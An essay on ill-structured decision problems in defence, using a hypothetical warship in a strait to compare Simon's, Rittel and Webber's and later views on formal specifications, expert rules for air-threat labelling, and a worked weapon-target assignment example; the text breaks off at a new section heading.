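# Ill-structured decision problems in defence and the limits of formal specifications and expert rules

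## Defence decisions, formal specifications and expert rules

In an ill-structured decision problem, part of the work is deciding what the problem is. Military staffs deal with such problems alongside others that a computer can solve outright, and a ship's crew may face both kinds on the same day.

An imaginary warship is on escort duty in a narrow strait when its radar picks up four missiles heading towards it. The crew has perhaps a minute to decide how to assign the ship's eight interceptors to the missiles. Everyone aboard wants the same result and knows what is in the launcher, and engineers have measured on test ranges how often that type of interceptor hits. Later that day, the captain and the headquarters ashore have to decide what the ship's presence in the strait should achieve over the coming month. It could be there to keep a neighbouring state's patrol boats from seizing tankers,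 to convince insurers that the passage is safe, to show support for an ally, or simply to watch. These aims sometimes conflict. Sailing close to the patrol boats may protect one tanker but start a clash that closes the strait to all tankers.

### Well-defined and ill-structured problems

A well-defined (or "well-structured") problem has a definite test for solutions and a complete, usable description of the possible situations, the moves between them and what each move does. An ill-structured problem lacks one or more of those features, so people have to define the problem as well as solve it. Military writers often say "wicked" where psychologists say "ill-structured".

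Much of this vocabulary goes back to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed six requirements for a well-structured problem and observed that "ill structured" had until then been a leftover label for any problem that did not meet them. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, described ill-structured tasks by how people work on them. People spend part of their effort finding the goals and constraints, then refining and reformulating them as they go.

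A problem space is the set of situations that a solver can represent and the moves between them. For the missile attack, a situation is a list of the missiles still in flight and the interceptors still in the launcher, and a move is a launch. If the eight interceptors are identical, there are 495 ways to divide up to eight of them among four missiles, and a laptop can check them all. Nobody can write a complete list of the options for the ship's presence in the strait. They include a patrol pattern, a radio warning, a joint exercise with another navy, a diplomatic note and going home, and somebody may still think of another. Simon made the same observation about an architect designing a house, who may at any stage think of a material or a form that was on no earlier list.

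A criterion is a test or measure for judging a proposed solution. In the missile attack, it could be the average number of missiles that get through, so a plan that lets through 0.3 is better than one that lets through 0.5. For the ship's presence, a month without a seizure could mean that the ship succeeded or that the patrol boats' crews never intended to seize anything. An officer who thinks the ship is there to reassure an ally would want a different measure.

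Danger and time pressure do not make a problem ill-structured. Deciding how to respond to the missile attack is much more urgent than the ship's other decision and more likely to involve deaths, but it is also closer to being well-defined.

### What a specification and a rule look like

A formal specification is a statement of goals, states, actions and constraints exact enough for a machine to apply. The core of one for the missile attack could be a single objective with two constraints:

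```
Minimise     E[H]
subject to   N ≤ 8
             every target carries the label "hostile"
```

H is the number of missiles that hit the ship, E[H] is its average over many repetitions of the same attack, and N is the number of interceptors the crew fires. Given a hit probability for each pairing of interceptor and missile, a program can compute E[H] for any plan and pick the plan with the lowest value. The last line can be applied only after someone, or something, has decided what is hostile.

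Designers often write expert rule sets, also called expert systems, for that decision. They draw if-then rules from specialists, and a program runs them. One rule for judging an air track might read as follows, with invented thresholds.

```
IF     speed is above 400 knots
AND    altitude is below 5,000 feet
AND    the aircraft gives no valid identification reply
AND    it is more than 5 nautical miles from any air corridor
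THEN   label the track "possible hostile" and alert the watch officer
```

A track is the record that a ship's computers build from repeated detections of one object, with its position, height, speed and heading. The identification reply is a coded radio answer that equipment on a friendly aircraft sends when a radar challenges it. Air corridors are routes where a crew expects legitimate traffic. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines one military version, the low-level transit route, as a temporary corridor meant to reduce the risk to friendly aircraft from their own side's air defences.

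The conditions in the rule resemble the cues that real crews use. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher reviewed a series of studies of how the US Navy judges air threats and described a model built from the data. An earlier study by Liebhaber and Smith, summarised in *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, found that officers on watch compare each track with templates drawn from 22 factors. The most important factors included speed, altitude, course, point of origin, signal emissions and the identification reply. Each factor had a different range of values for friendly, neutral and hostile aircraft.

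Four conditions therefore cover only a small part of what an experienced officer considers. Adding the other eighteen is difficult because, if every factor can point to friendly, neutral or hostile, there are 3²², or about 31 billion, possible combinations, and no specialist can state a verdict on each. The designers have to rank the factors or give them weights. If a track's speed suggests it is hostile but its point of origin suggests it is neutral, the ranking or weights determine which factor prevails.

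Engineers check such a system in two ways. Verification is checking whether the system meets its specification. For the rule above, a tester could feed in tracks at 399 and 401 knots, with the other conditions met, and see whether the program labels only the faster one. Validation is checking whether the specification meets the real need, which here means helping the crew in this strait tell an attacker from a charter flight that has strayed off its route with a broken transponder. The program could pass every verification test and still label the charter flight "possible hostile", because that flight satisfies all four conditions. To validate the rule, somebody has to know what traffic uses the strait, how the crew will react to an alert, and how the commander weighs a missed attack against a false alarm. Some of this depends on the ship's mission.

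### From the rule to the commander

Both of the ship's decisions are part of command and control, the processes by which commanders direct forces, from sensing to planning to orders. The US Department of Defense's dictionary emphasizes authority, defining command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over forces to accomplish a mission. Under that definition, a program that labels tracks is equipment for command and control, and the authority stays with a person.

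Rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a unit may use force, govern whether a crew may launch against an aircraft labelled "possible hostile". Some parts, such as a ban on firing into another state's airspace, are easy to code. Others require judgment. For example, an order may allow the crew to fire on an aircraft that shows hostile intent, which the crew must judge from its behaviour. Rules of engagement bind the people who receive them, but in the United States doctrine, the written guidance on how to conduct operations, has a looser status. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, joint doctrine has counted as official advice since January 2019, with the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations".

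Staffs follow a planning procedure for decisions on the scale of the ship's month in the strait. In the seven-step joint planning process that the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy teaches, the second step, after planning initiation, is mission analysis, in which the staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The commander, with the staff's support, is supposed to have begun defining the problem during initiation. The staff later develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission, such as staying close to the tankers or patrolling the far shore.

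Once an operation is under way, the staff uses measures of effectiveness to judge whether it is serving its purpose. The Department of Defense distinguishes these from measures of performance, which track whether the force is doing its own tasks. Hours on patrol would be a measure of performance for the ship. The number of tankers that pass through each week could be a measure of effectiveness, but only if the purpose is to keep trade moving. If the purpose is to reassure an ally, that number may rise while the operation fails. Even if the staff defines both measures exactly and has a computer plot them daily, the captain cannot work out from them which purpose to adopt.

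### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Operational decisions are about how to use forces in a campaign against an opponent who thinks and reacts. The strong claim is that formal specifications and expert rules cannot capture these decisions, while a weaker claim is that the specifications and rules capture parts of a decision, and that people must choose and join the parts.

*War planning for wicked problems* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009) argues that the US military's planning system does not suit decisions about how to fight. The system grew up around the hardest US planning task of the Cold War, moving forces to Europe. Computers suited that task, which meant matching thousands of people and heavy items of equipment to hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Planners then used the same system to decide how to fight. The article contends that experts disagree about what the problem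 is as often as they disagree about the solution, and that each way of stating the problem leads to its own solution. On this view, a procedure that starts after the problem has been defined starts too late. For example, a staff that attributes an insurgency to a small group of terrorists will plan a different campaign from one that sees a popular revolt fed by poor governance and grievance.

The article argues from professional experience, uses Iraq and Afghanistan as its main examples, and offers no measurements. It criticises a planning procedure that people carry out, so it applies only indirectly to software. It accepts that some things can be fixed in advance. It says that the commander must at some point settle on one definition of the problem so that planning can go ahead, and that the staff should keep the rival definitions as the basis for alternative plans.

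Some people who build decision aids support the weak form. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, reported on studies for the German Ministry of Defence that examined software for army commanders at brigade level and above. They wanted such software to become an integral part of command systems, so their account of its limits is more convincing. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run operations, works best once someone has defined a clear sub-decision, such as the choice of a route. But commanders most need help with complete decisions, such as a whole operations plan, and with decisions that arise only once. Tolk and Kunde would let machines make the simple decisions and leave the complex ones to the commander, with software in support.

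The critics accept that computers suited deployment, and the advocates accept that they would not hand a whole campaign plan over to them. The two sides still disagree about joining the parts. Simon's example was a British official's account of how a battleship was designed in the early twentieth century. Naval chiefs set out in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. Specialists in engines, ordnance, torpedoes and signals then worked on their own portions, each of which looked fairly well structured. When the requirements conflicted, officials met at round-table conferences and agreed on compromises. About fourteen departments took part, and the process as a whole met none of Simon's requirements for a well-structured problem.

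A defender of the weak form can argue that people at those conferences did work that no specification covered. Simon concluded instead that there was no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that machines would need a new kind of process to deal with the ill-structured ones. If he was right, the joining is more work of the same kind, and the weak form describes only the state of the tools at a given date. The "cannot" in the strong form may mean that no specification could ever do the job, or only that nobody has yet written one at a tolerable cost. A record of failures supports the second reading far better.

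### Kinds of evidence

Six bodies of evidence bear on the claim, and each is relevant to a different question. Theory, beginning with Simon's requirements, can establish what a specification must contain before a machine can use it, but not how often real military decisions fall short of those requirements. For that, one can turn to the classifications that analysts and armed forces have made of their own problems. These indicate where practitioners have found formal methods useful, but they are weak evidence that the methods must fail elsewhere.

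Field studies of experienced commanders can show whether officers compare options against a criterion or do something else. They usually cannot show whether a formal method would have done better in the same case, because nobody ran one. Experiments can make that comparison by having some planners use a rule-based aid and others work without it. But experimenters need a way to score the plans, so they tend to choose tasks for which a score exists. A good result for the aid on such a task is little evidence of how it would perform on tasks that have no agreed score.

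Accident reports are the best source on the gap between verification and validation, because air-defence systems in service have contributed to the shooting down of friendly and civil aircraft. But the reports leave out the many engagements and non-engagements in which the same rules worked, so they can show how a failure happened but not how common such failures are.

The newest evidence comes from tests of AI systems on planning problems with no agreed answer. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from large amounts of text rather than relying on a specialist's hand-written rules. If one succeeded, that would be evidence against the idea that only people can frame such problems, but it would have little effect on the claim about specifications and expert rules. Graders often use a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. Those experts have already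 decided what a good plan must contain, so a model that meets every requirement has met their definition of the problem.

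## What a problem needs in order to be well-defined

Simon thought it impossible to define a well-structured problem formally, so he offered the six requirements instead, all of which other people had proposed. He treated a problem as well structured to the extent that it met some or all of them. Whether it does so depends partly on the solver, because a computer may complete in a second a search that would be impractical by hand.

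### The six requirements

1. A definite test exists for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it. The average number of hits serves for the missile attack.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting situation, the goal and every other situation that the solver may reach or consider along the way.
3. A problem space can also represent the moves, including moves that the solver may think about without being able to make them. The crew cannot fire a ninth interceptor, but a planner may want to know how much a ninth would have helped.
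4. One or more problem spaces can represent anything the solver can learn about the problem. If a lookout reports that one missile is trailing smoke, a program that stores only counts of missiles and interceptors has nowhere to put that fact.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model of what each move does is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and searching. A fact in an archive ashore is no use to a crew that has one minute.

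A well-defined problem requires a completely accurate model, and even the missile attack meets this requirement only to a good approximation. The hit probability comes from test ranges, and the missiles in the strait may fly lower than the targets on the range did or arrive in worse weather.

The list resembles what a person had to supply to the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote in the late 1950s to solve puzzles and prove theorems in logic. GPS needed five inputs:

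- a description of the solution, or a test for recognising it
- a vocabulary for describing the starting situation, the goal and the situations in between
- a set of operators, which are the moves, with the conditions under which each one applies
- a list of differences between situations, with tests for detecting them
- a table showing which operators reduce which differences

GPS compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked in the table for an operator that would reduce it. If the conditions for that operator did not hold, it made meeting them a subgoal. Suppose a tank is at a depot and has to get to a port. The difference is its location, and the table lists a rail journey as one way to change a location. A rail journey requires a flat wagon, so finding one becomes the subgoal.

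The test, the vocabulary and the operators closely match the requirements for a test, a space of situations and a set of moves. The differences and the table correspond to the requirement about knowledge. None of the five inputs corresponds to an accurate model of the world, because GPS worked only on the formal statement of the problem. If a flood had washed away the railway line and nobody had changed the inputs, the program would have produced the same plan. Even a complete set of inputs did not guarantee an answer, because the number of steps could be far too large, although each step took little computation.

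### Theorems and chess

Simon found that even proving a theorem in formal logic, which looks like an extreme case of a well-structured problem, fails the requirement about knowledge for at least some solvers. A program can check a finished proof line by line, and the proof does not depend on facts about the outside world. But a person who is stuck may stop manipulating formulas and draw up a truth table, or borrow an idea from the proof of a similar theorem, and that knowledge lies outside the original problem space. Programs could already do some of this by 1973, so Simon was not claiming that only people can. A proof that is out of reach in one space may be easy in another, and a problem is not completely defined in advance if the solver may bring in new resources midway.

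*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) describes a puzzle in which changing the problem space makes search unnecessary. The solver is given a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, leaving 62 squares, and must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover it. A program could try one arrangement after another, but counting colours shows that none can work. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each.

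Chess adds difficulties with the test and with the model of the world. Every position has a best move in principle, but no computer can search every possible game to find it. If each side has about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 729 million ways to play the next three moves on each side. A program therefore gives positions an approximate score, based on material, king safety and so on, and picks the move that leads to the best score. Maximising that score is a well-structured problem, but the move with the best score may still lose the game.

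The opponent then replies, perhaps with a move the program did not predict. The program cannot take back its own move, so it has to calculate again from the new position. Simon concluded that chess may be well structured during the choice of a single move but is ill structured over the whole game, because playing a game means continually redefining the problem. Military campaigns are similar in that a staff can calculate the fuel for tomorrow's convoy, but the reason for sending convoys may change from month to month.

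Chess programs were modest players in 1973 and now beat the best humans, although nobody has solved the game. Their success supports Simon's view that a machine can handle a problem that is ill structured as a whole. But chess has two features that a military campaign lacks. Every game ends in an undisputed win, loss or draw, and a program can play millions of games to learn which scores go with winning.

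The table below applies the requirements to the battleship and to a military campaign. The battleship example comes from a 1923 account by Sir Oswyn Murray, the senior civil servant at the Admiralty. Simon gave only an overall verdict on it, so the reasons in that column draw on Murray's account and Simon's analysis of designing a house. The campaign column extends the same tests to a case Simon did not discuss.

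| Requirement | Theorem proving | Chess | Battleship design | Planning a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test that a machine can apply | Met by a proof checker | Met at the end of a game; during play, only an approximate score | Not met; officials settle for compromises between speed, guns and armour | Not met; governments and commanders may disagree about what success is |
| A space of situations | Met, if the solver considers only properly formed formulas | Met for board positions | Not met; each department brings in new features | Not met; the situation includes what opponents and allies believe |
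| Moves the space can represent | Met for legal steps; a solver may want others, such as working backwards | Met for legal moves, with the same reservation | Not met; the options grow as specialists join | Not met; both sides can invent new moves |
| Knowledge the space can represent | Met only if the solver stays within the original logic | Met only if the solver keeps to one way of describing positions | Not met; the knowledge is spread over some fourteen departments | Not met; relevant facts may come from law, history or local politics |
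| An accurate model of the world | Does not arise | Exact for the rules, unreliable for the opponent's replies | Not met; drawings predict the finished ship imperfectly | Not met; the opponent reacts to the plan |
| Practicable computing and search | Met for single steps, often not for a hard proof | Met for single steps, not for the whole game | Not met; some information appears only late in the work | Not met; some information stays hidden until after the decision |

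### A solver with a memory

From these examples Simon concluded that the problems people meet in the world are best regarded as ill structured, and become well structured only as somebody prepares them for a solver. Simon and Newell rejected the inference that this preparation is the real problem-solving and the rest is clerical. They argued that, if it were, a person working through a series of similar tasks would find a problem only in the first, since the same preparation would serve for all the others. The argument works well for missile attacks, where a crew that has drilled for months still faces a difficult minute. It is weaker for campaigns, because a staff seldom faces a second one of the same type. Simon himself granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

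He then asked how a familiar type of program could work on a problem that nobody had fully prepared. He proposed a design with two main parts. The first is a problem solver like GPS, which works on a small, well-structured problem at any given moment. The second is a large long-term memory with a mechanism that recognises features of the current problem and retrieves whatever the memory associates with them, such as a new constraint, subgoal or source of options. The mechanism adds this material to the problem, interrupting the solver if necessary, and the solver continues with the altered version.

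An architect designing a house follows this cycle. The architect first thinks of the main parts of the house, including the heating. Turning to the heating, the architect remembers or looks up in a handbook that the system should keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. The architect now has a well-structured problem and can calculate how large the heating system must be, although the client may never have mentioned a temperature.

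Simon thought that collecting all the relevant information at the start would gain nothing, because the solver can handle only a few items at a time and would still have to search the collection for whatever it needed next. An observer would see the same shifting from one version of the problem to another. New information can also come from outside. A robot works from a simplified internal picture of its surroundings and has to revise the picture whenever an action has an unexpected result.

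In the battleship case, the Admiralty's departments took the place of the memory. Specialists joined in turn, beginning with engines and guns once the hull had an approximate shape, and brought requirements that the naval chiefs had not stated. Simon pointed out that when designers work this way, a later step may undo an earlier one without anybody noticing, and some requirements may never come to mind. The result also depends on the order in which the designers take up the parts. A campaign staff that consults its lawyers and supply officers after choosing a course of action may well produce a different plan than if it had consulted them first.

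In a 1969 article, Newell described ill-structured problems as those for which only weak methods are available. A weak method needs little knowledge of the particular problem, so it applies widely but offers little guarantee of success. The simplest is to generate candidate solutions and test each one. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* took up Newell's idea that all other methods improve on one fundamental method. It derived several of them by building tests into the step that generates candidates, though some derivations also required other changes to the program.

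In the missile attack, a crude generator could assign anything from zero to eight interceptors to each of the four missiles, which makes 6,561 plans, and a test could then reject every plan that uses more than eight in total. A generator with the eight-interceptor limit built in produces only the 495 plans that pass. Nobody has agreed on a test for the ship's month in the strait, so even the crude method of generating plans and then testing them is missing one of its two parts.

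Simon suspected that well-structured and ill-structured problems might differ only in the amount of relevant knowledge. In his view, programs needed a very large memory of the right sort, which they had mostly lacked until then, but no new kind of mechanism. He warned that such a system would fit new facts to the formats it already had, which helps with understanding them but also tends to preserve the existing statement of the problem. This is a serious drawback for a staff that has started from the wrong statement.

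### Open constraints and wicked problems

Simon built on the work of Walter Reitman, who had written about "ill-defined" problems in the 1960s. Reitman analysed the recorded thoughts of a composer writing a fugue. The main initial requirement was that the piece should be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint because it leaves most of the piece unspecified. The composer supplied the rest while working, dividing the fugue into an exposition, a development and a conclusion, each of which brought its own requirements.

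"Show support for an ally" is also an open constraint. One staff may close it by planning a port visit, which then requires a date, a berth and an agreed statement for reporters. Another may choose a joint patrol, which requires work on radio frequencies and rules of engagement. Both choices carry out the order, but they give the staffs different problems to solve.

Reitman's account gave Simon a process that a program might imitate. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, were much more pessimistic. Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning, both at Berkeley, and they were writing about public policy. They listed ten properties of what they called wicked problems:

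1. Nobody can state the problem definitively.
2. There is no natural point at which to stop working on it.
3. Solutions are better or worse, never true or false.
4. There is no immediate or final test of a solution.
5. Every attempt counts, because it leaves lasting effects and planners cannot learn by trial and error.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions or all the permissible moves.
7. Every such problem is essentially unique.
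8. Every such problem may be a symptom of another one.
9. People can explain the problem in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
10. Planners have no right to be wrong, since other people live with the consequences.

Some of these properties, such as the lack of a final test and of a complete list of moves, restate Simon's requirements in the negative. Rittel and Webber's main addition is politics. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so calling a policy optimal makes no sense without severe qualifications. Simon's examples involve less of this disagreement, since his architect had a single client and his naval chiefs could at least agree on the general lines of the ship.

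### What more knowledge or computing could cure

Better information or a faster computer would narrow some of the gaps in an ill-structured problem. For the ship in the strait, a good intelligence source might reveal the patrol boats' orders, and a program could search thousands of patrol patterns and find one no officer had thought of. Neither would help with a disagreement over values.

Suppose that the staff expects four attempts to seize tankers during the month. If the ship stays close to the tankers, it will stop three of the four, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a clash that closes the strait. If it patrols the far shore, it will stop only one, with a 2 per cent chance of a clash. Let w be the number of seizures that would be as bad as one closure. The expected losses, counted in seizures, are then:

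```
Stay close to the tankers:    1 + 0.10w
Patrol the far shore:         3 + 0.02w
```

The two plans are equally good when w is 25. The ship should stay close if w is lower and keep away if it is higher. Better intelligence might change the 10 per cent to 6, which would move the break-even point to 50. But intelligence about the patrol boats cannot determine w. A tanker company might put it at 10 and a government that depends on imported oil might put it at 100, even if the two agreed on every fact.

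A commander can resolve this in a way that city planners often cannot, by picking a value for w and ordering the staff to use it, which gives the staff a criterion. This difference between a military headquarters and the pluralistic society that Rittel and Webber had in mind makes some military problems more tractable than their list would suggest. But the order does not show that the company or the government was mistaken, and neither has to obey it. If the ally withdraws its ports because it would have chosen a different value, the disagreement is again part of the problem.

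Estimates of risk are also hard to check when a decision arises only once. If the true risk of a clash is 10 per cent, the month will pass quietly nine times out of ten, and if it is 2 per cent, 98 times out of 100. One quiet month therefore gives the staff almost no evidence about which figure was right. The crew facing the missiles also has only one attempt, and its mistakes are just as permanent, but engineers have fired the same type of interceptor many times. So the irreversibility of a decision matters less here than the shortage of comparable cases. Simulations and exercises can provide some substitutes, but their results are only as good as the designers' model of how the patrol boats' crews will react, and an accurate model is one of the things the problem lacks.

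### A difference of degree or of kind

The argument so far has compared problems on paper. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, compared recordings of people solving them. Professional designers worked for two to three hours each on tasks such as an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, thinking aloud throughout. For the well-structured side, Goel took published recordings of undergraduates solving a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit:

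```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT        (given: D = 5)
```

Anyone can check the answer, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, by adding it up.

Overt deduction produced 41 per cent of the statements in the puzzle recordings but 1.3 per cent of those in the design recordings. The designers mostly retrieved ideas from memory and adapted them. They also divided their work differently from the puzzle-solvers. An architect split the post office into 34 parts and attended to about 83 of the 1,122 logically possible connections among them, or 7.4 per cent. One puzzle-solver, working with six columns, made 6 of the 30 possible connections, or 20 per cent. A digit carried from one column of the puzzle always affects the next, whereas a designer has considerable freedom to decide which connections matter.

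Goel traced much of this to the type of constraint. The rules of a puzzle are constitutive, so anyone who breaks them has stopped doing the puzzle. Most constraints on a design are negotiable. An architect whose client asks for a new house may legitimately persuade the client to renovate the old one. The designers in the recordings tried to change the task to suit what they already knew how to do.

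In the formal specification for the missile attack, the limit of eight interceptors is a physical fact about the launcher. The line that allows the crew to engage only targets labelled "hostile" rests on an order, which the captain can ask headquarters to amend. A program that reads the specification treats both lines the same way.

The study's results come from only three design recordings and two puzzle recordings. The designers were experienced professionals and the puzzle-solvers were students, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the problems. Goel deliberately picked typical examples of each category to bring out the contrast, which is a reasonable way to find out how the extremes differ but does not show whether there is a boundary between them. Goel also reported that the two types of problem are hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and operators,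 where researchers generally define problem spaces. The differences appear only in the larger organisation of the work.

Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, objected to Simon's logic. Well-structured and ill-structured problems may differ even if the line between them is hard to draw, and the solution of an ill-structured problem may include many well-structured steps without consisting entirely of them. Dorst also found the argument circular, because Simon modelled both kinds of problem in the same way and then concluded that they needed the same kind of process. In the crucial step, the architect's memory turns a vague task into a definite one. Simon's design assigns this step to a "noticing and evoking mechanism" but says little about how the mechanism selects what to notice.

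In a study by Dorst and Nigel Cross, designers developed the problem and the solution together, changing each until the two fitted. Dorst inferred that one cannot assume a fixed "design problem" at any point in the work. He borrowed an example from Armand Hatchuel, a French management theorist. Friends who want to see a good film have a problem to solve, whereas friends planning a party have to work out both what the party will be and how they will decide.

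The criticism of Simon's logic is sound, since vagueness at the boundary proves very little. But his second argument was the design itself, which already allows for a problem that changes while the solver works on it. The criticism of the noticing mechanism is more serious, because a staff that thinks of the insurers in the first week will plan a different operation from one that never thinks of them. Simon's diagram gives no way to tell in advance which staff one has. Dorst's own replacement, which he called a "fledgling theory", treats design as resolving paradoxes between conflicting points of view.

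After four decades of further research, Reed (2015) agreed with Simon, with a qualification, in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*. He compared how people represent problems, recall familiar patterns and search for answers in puzzles, insight puzzles, classroom problems and design problems. He concluded that the same information-processing principles apply to all of them, but apply differently as the problems become more ill structured.

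Reed's conclusion fits Goel's data and suggests that part of the dispute is about levels of description. The elementary steps may be the same throughout, even though the work as a whole differs a great deal. That is enough to support Simon against the claim that ill-structured problems need some unknown mental power. It helps the designer of a rule set much less, because the designer needs to know which constraints people will renegotiate.

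### Who prepares the problem

Roitblat restates the objection for modern AI. He argues that AI has succeeded where people first turned an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one, and he calls this reliance on human preparation "anthropogenic debt". For generative models, the human contributions he lists include the training data, network design, training task, feedback, choice of problems and prompt, while the machine only adjusts parameters. He classes chess as well structured based on Simon's list, although Simon argued that a whole game is not well structured. He credits the solution of chess to whoever first thought of representing it as a tree of moves.

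One of Roitblat's examples is the Bongard problem, in which a person looks at two sets of six drawings and must identify a feature that the first set shares and the second lacks. The feature could be almost anything visual. In 2018, the researcher Kharagorgiev made the task manageable by training a network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, then having it choose only which of two pictures belonged with a group. The network did passably well. Roitblat comments that Kharagorgiev supplied most of the intelligence by deciding how to simplify the task.

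The example is convincing for GPS and for expert rule sets, whose designers choose every condition, but less so as a general account of AI in late 2026. Roitblat was writing in early 2025, and some of his views on what language models could not do have dated. GPS needed all five inputs in exact form before it could start. A planner can now describe the strait in a paragraph, and a language model can draft a structure for the problem, with a list of possible purposes, a measure for each and several courses of action. The quality of such drafts needs testing, but they require much less human preparation than GPS did.

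The model and the human planner both learned from plans and textbooks that people wrote. If Roitblat objects that the model relied on its training data and instructions, he ought to count staff college and doctrine as similar help for the officer. His argument is also hard to test, because he holds that a correct answer never shows how a system reached it. On that view, a high score on an open-ended task in 2025 or 2026 cannot refute him, but we cannot learn much about the method from a low score either. A more useful test would be to give a system the raw situation and see whether it raises a purpose or a constraint that the people who set the task had missed but accept once they see it.

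A model may generate the figure that closing the strait is as bad as 25 seizures, along with sensible reasons for it, but somebody with authority over the ship still has to adopt that figure.

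## A worked air-defence example: what the formula leaves to judgment

Suppose the ship in the strait has fired five of its eight interceptors, and two of the four missiles are still coming. The crew has to divide the last three interceptors between those two missiles. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and few military decisions come closer to being well-defined.

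### The formula

The defender gives each threat a value, which is the loss if that threat gets through, and chooses how many interceptors to fire at each one so that the total expected loss is as small as possible:

```
Minimise     Σᵢ Vᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ
subject to   Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Nⱼ   for each type of interceptor j
             every xᵢⱼ is a whole number, zero or more
```

Vᵢ is the value of threat i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type j destroys it, xᵢⱼ is the number of type j interceptors the crew fires at it, and Nⱼ is the number of that type in the launcher. A threat survives only if every interceptor misses it, so the product is its chance of surviving. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states the problem essentially this way. Multiplying the chances assumes that each miss is independent of the others, which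 would be false if the interceptors all had the same faulty fuse.

An attacker choosing targets can use the same mathematics. The economist Alan Manne published an early version, "A Target-Assignment Problem", in *Operations Research* in 1958. "An Optimum Allocation of Different Weapons to a Target Complex", published there five years later, noted that methods for a single type of weapon already existed. Some gave whole numbers of weapons, while others treated the number as continuous and gave fractions.

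### Three interceptors and two missiles

Missile A is heading for the warship, and the staff has given it a value of 10. Missile B is heading for an empty tanker and has a value of 4. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying the missile it is fired at and a 0.3 chance of missing.

| Shots at A | Shots at B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 = 0.27 | 4 | 4.27 |
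| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 = 0.90 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.00 | 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 4 × 0.027 = 0.11 | 10.11 |

The best plan is two shots at A and one at B. A crew could find it without the table by placing one interceptor at a time where it prevents the most loss. The first shot would prevent a loss of 7 at A but only 2.8 at B, so it goes to A. The second goes to B, where it would still prevent 2.8, compared with 2.1 at A. The third goes to A, because it would prevent 2.1 there and only 0.84 at B. A continuous method gives 1.88 shots at A and 1.12 at B, which round to the same plan.

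How much depends on the figure of 4? If b is the value of B, the expected losses are:

```
Three shots at A:             0.27 + b
Two at A and one at B:        0.9 + 0.3b
One at A and two at B:        3 + 0.09b
```

The second line equals the third when 0.21b = 2.1, so the best split reverses if B is worth more than 10. The first two lines are equal when b is 0.9, and below that B is not worth a shot. Between 0.9 and 10 the plan stays the same, so two officers could disagree about the tanker's value by a factor of ten and still give the same order. This favours the formula, because rough values are often good enough.

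### How hard the calculation is

Assigning interceptors one at a time always works when they are identical, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose the ship has one long-range and one short-range interceptor, and missiles A and B are each worth 10. The long-range interceptor has a 0.9 chance of hitting A and a 0.8 chance of hitting B. The short-range one has a 0.8 chance of hitting A and a 0.1 chance of hitting B. The one-at-a-time method uses the long-range interceptor on A, because that prevents the largest loss, and leaves the short-range one for B. The expected loss is 10. Swapping the two interceptors reduces it to 4.

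With many types of interceptor, checking every plan soon becomes impractical. If each of twenty different interceptors can be fired at one of ten threats or held back, there are 11²⁰ possible plans, or about 670 billion billion. S. P. Lloyd and H. S. Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, a result that *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* explains for general readers. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem exactly in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

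The proof concerns the worst cases, so engineers use methods that usually get close to the best answer. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), from Bell Labs, cited the proof as its reason for using them. In 2007, Ravindra Ahuja and colleagues reported solving problems with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and finding nearly optimal answers for 200 of each within a few seconds.

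Recent work tackles larger or faster-changing versions of the problem. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts the one-at-a-time idea to several defenders that must coordinate with little communication. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a language model to update assignments during the engagement. According to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025), a solution is typically needed within a few seconds. Its solver runs on graphics processors and finished one standard mathematical test problem in about 10 seconds, while five other solvers took between 18 and 651 seconds. Because the test problem was abstract, the timing is only indirect evidence of how fast the solver would be in a missile attack.

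The Bell Labs program took its inputs from a separate "situation assessment module", and the later solvers need inputs too. A faster solver will find the best use of three interceptors sooner, but somebody still has to supply the 10 and the 4 and say what B is.

### When one track may be an airliner

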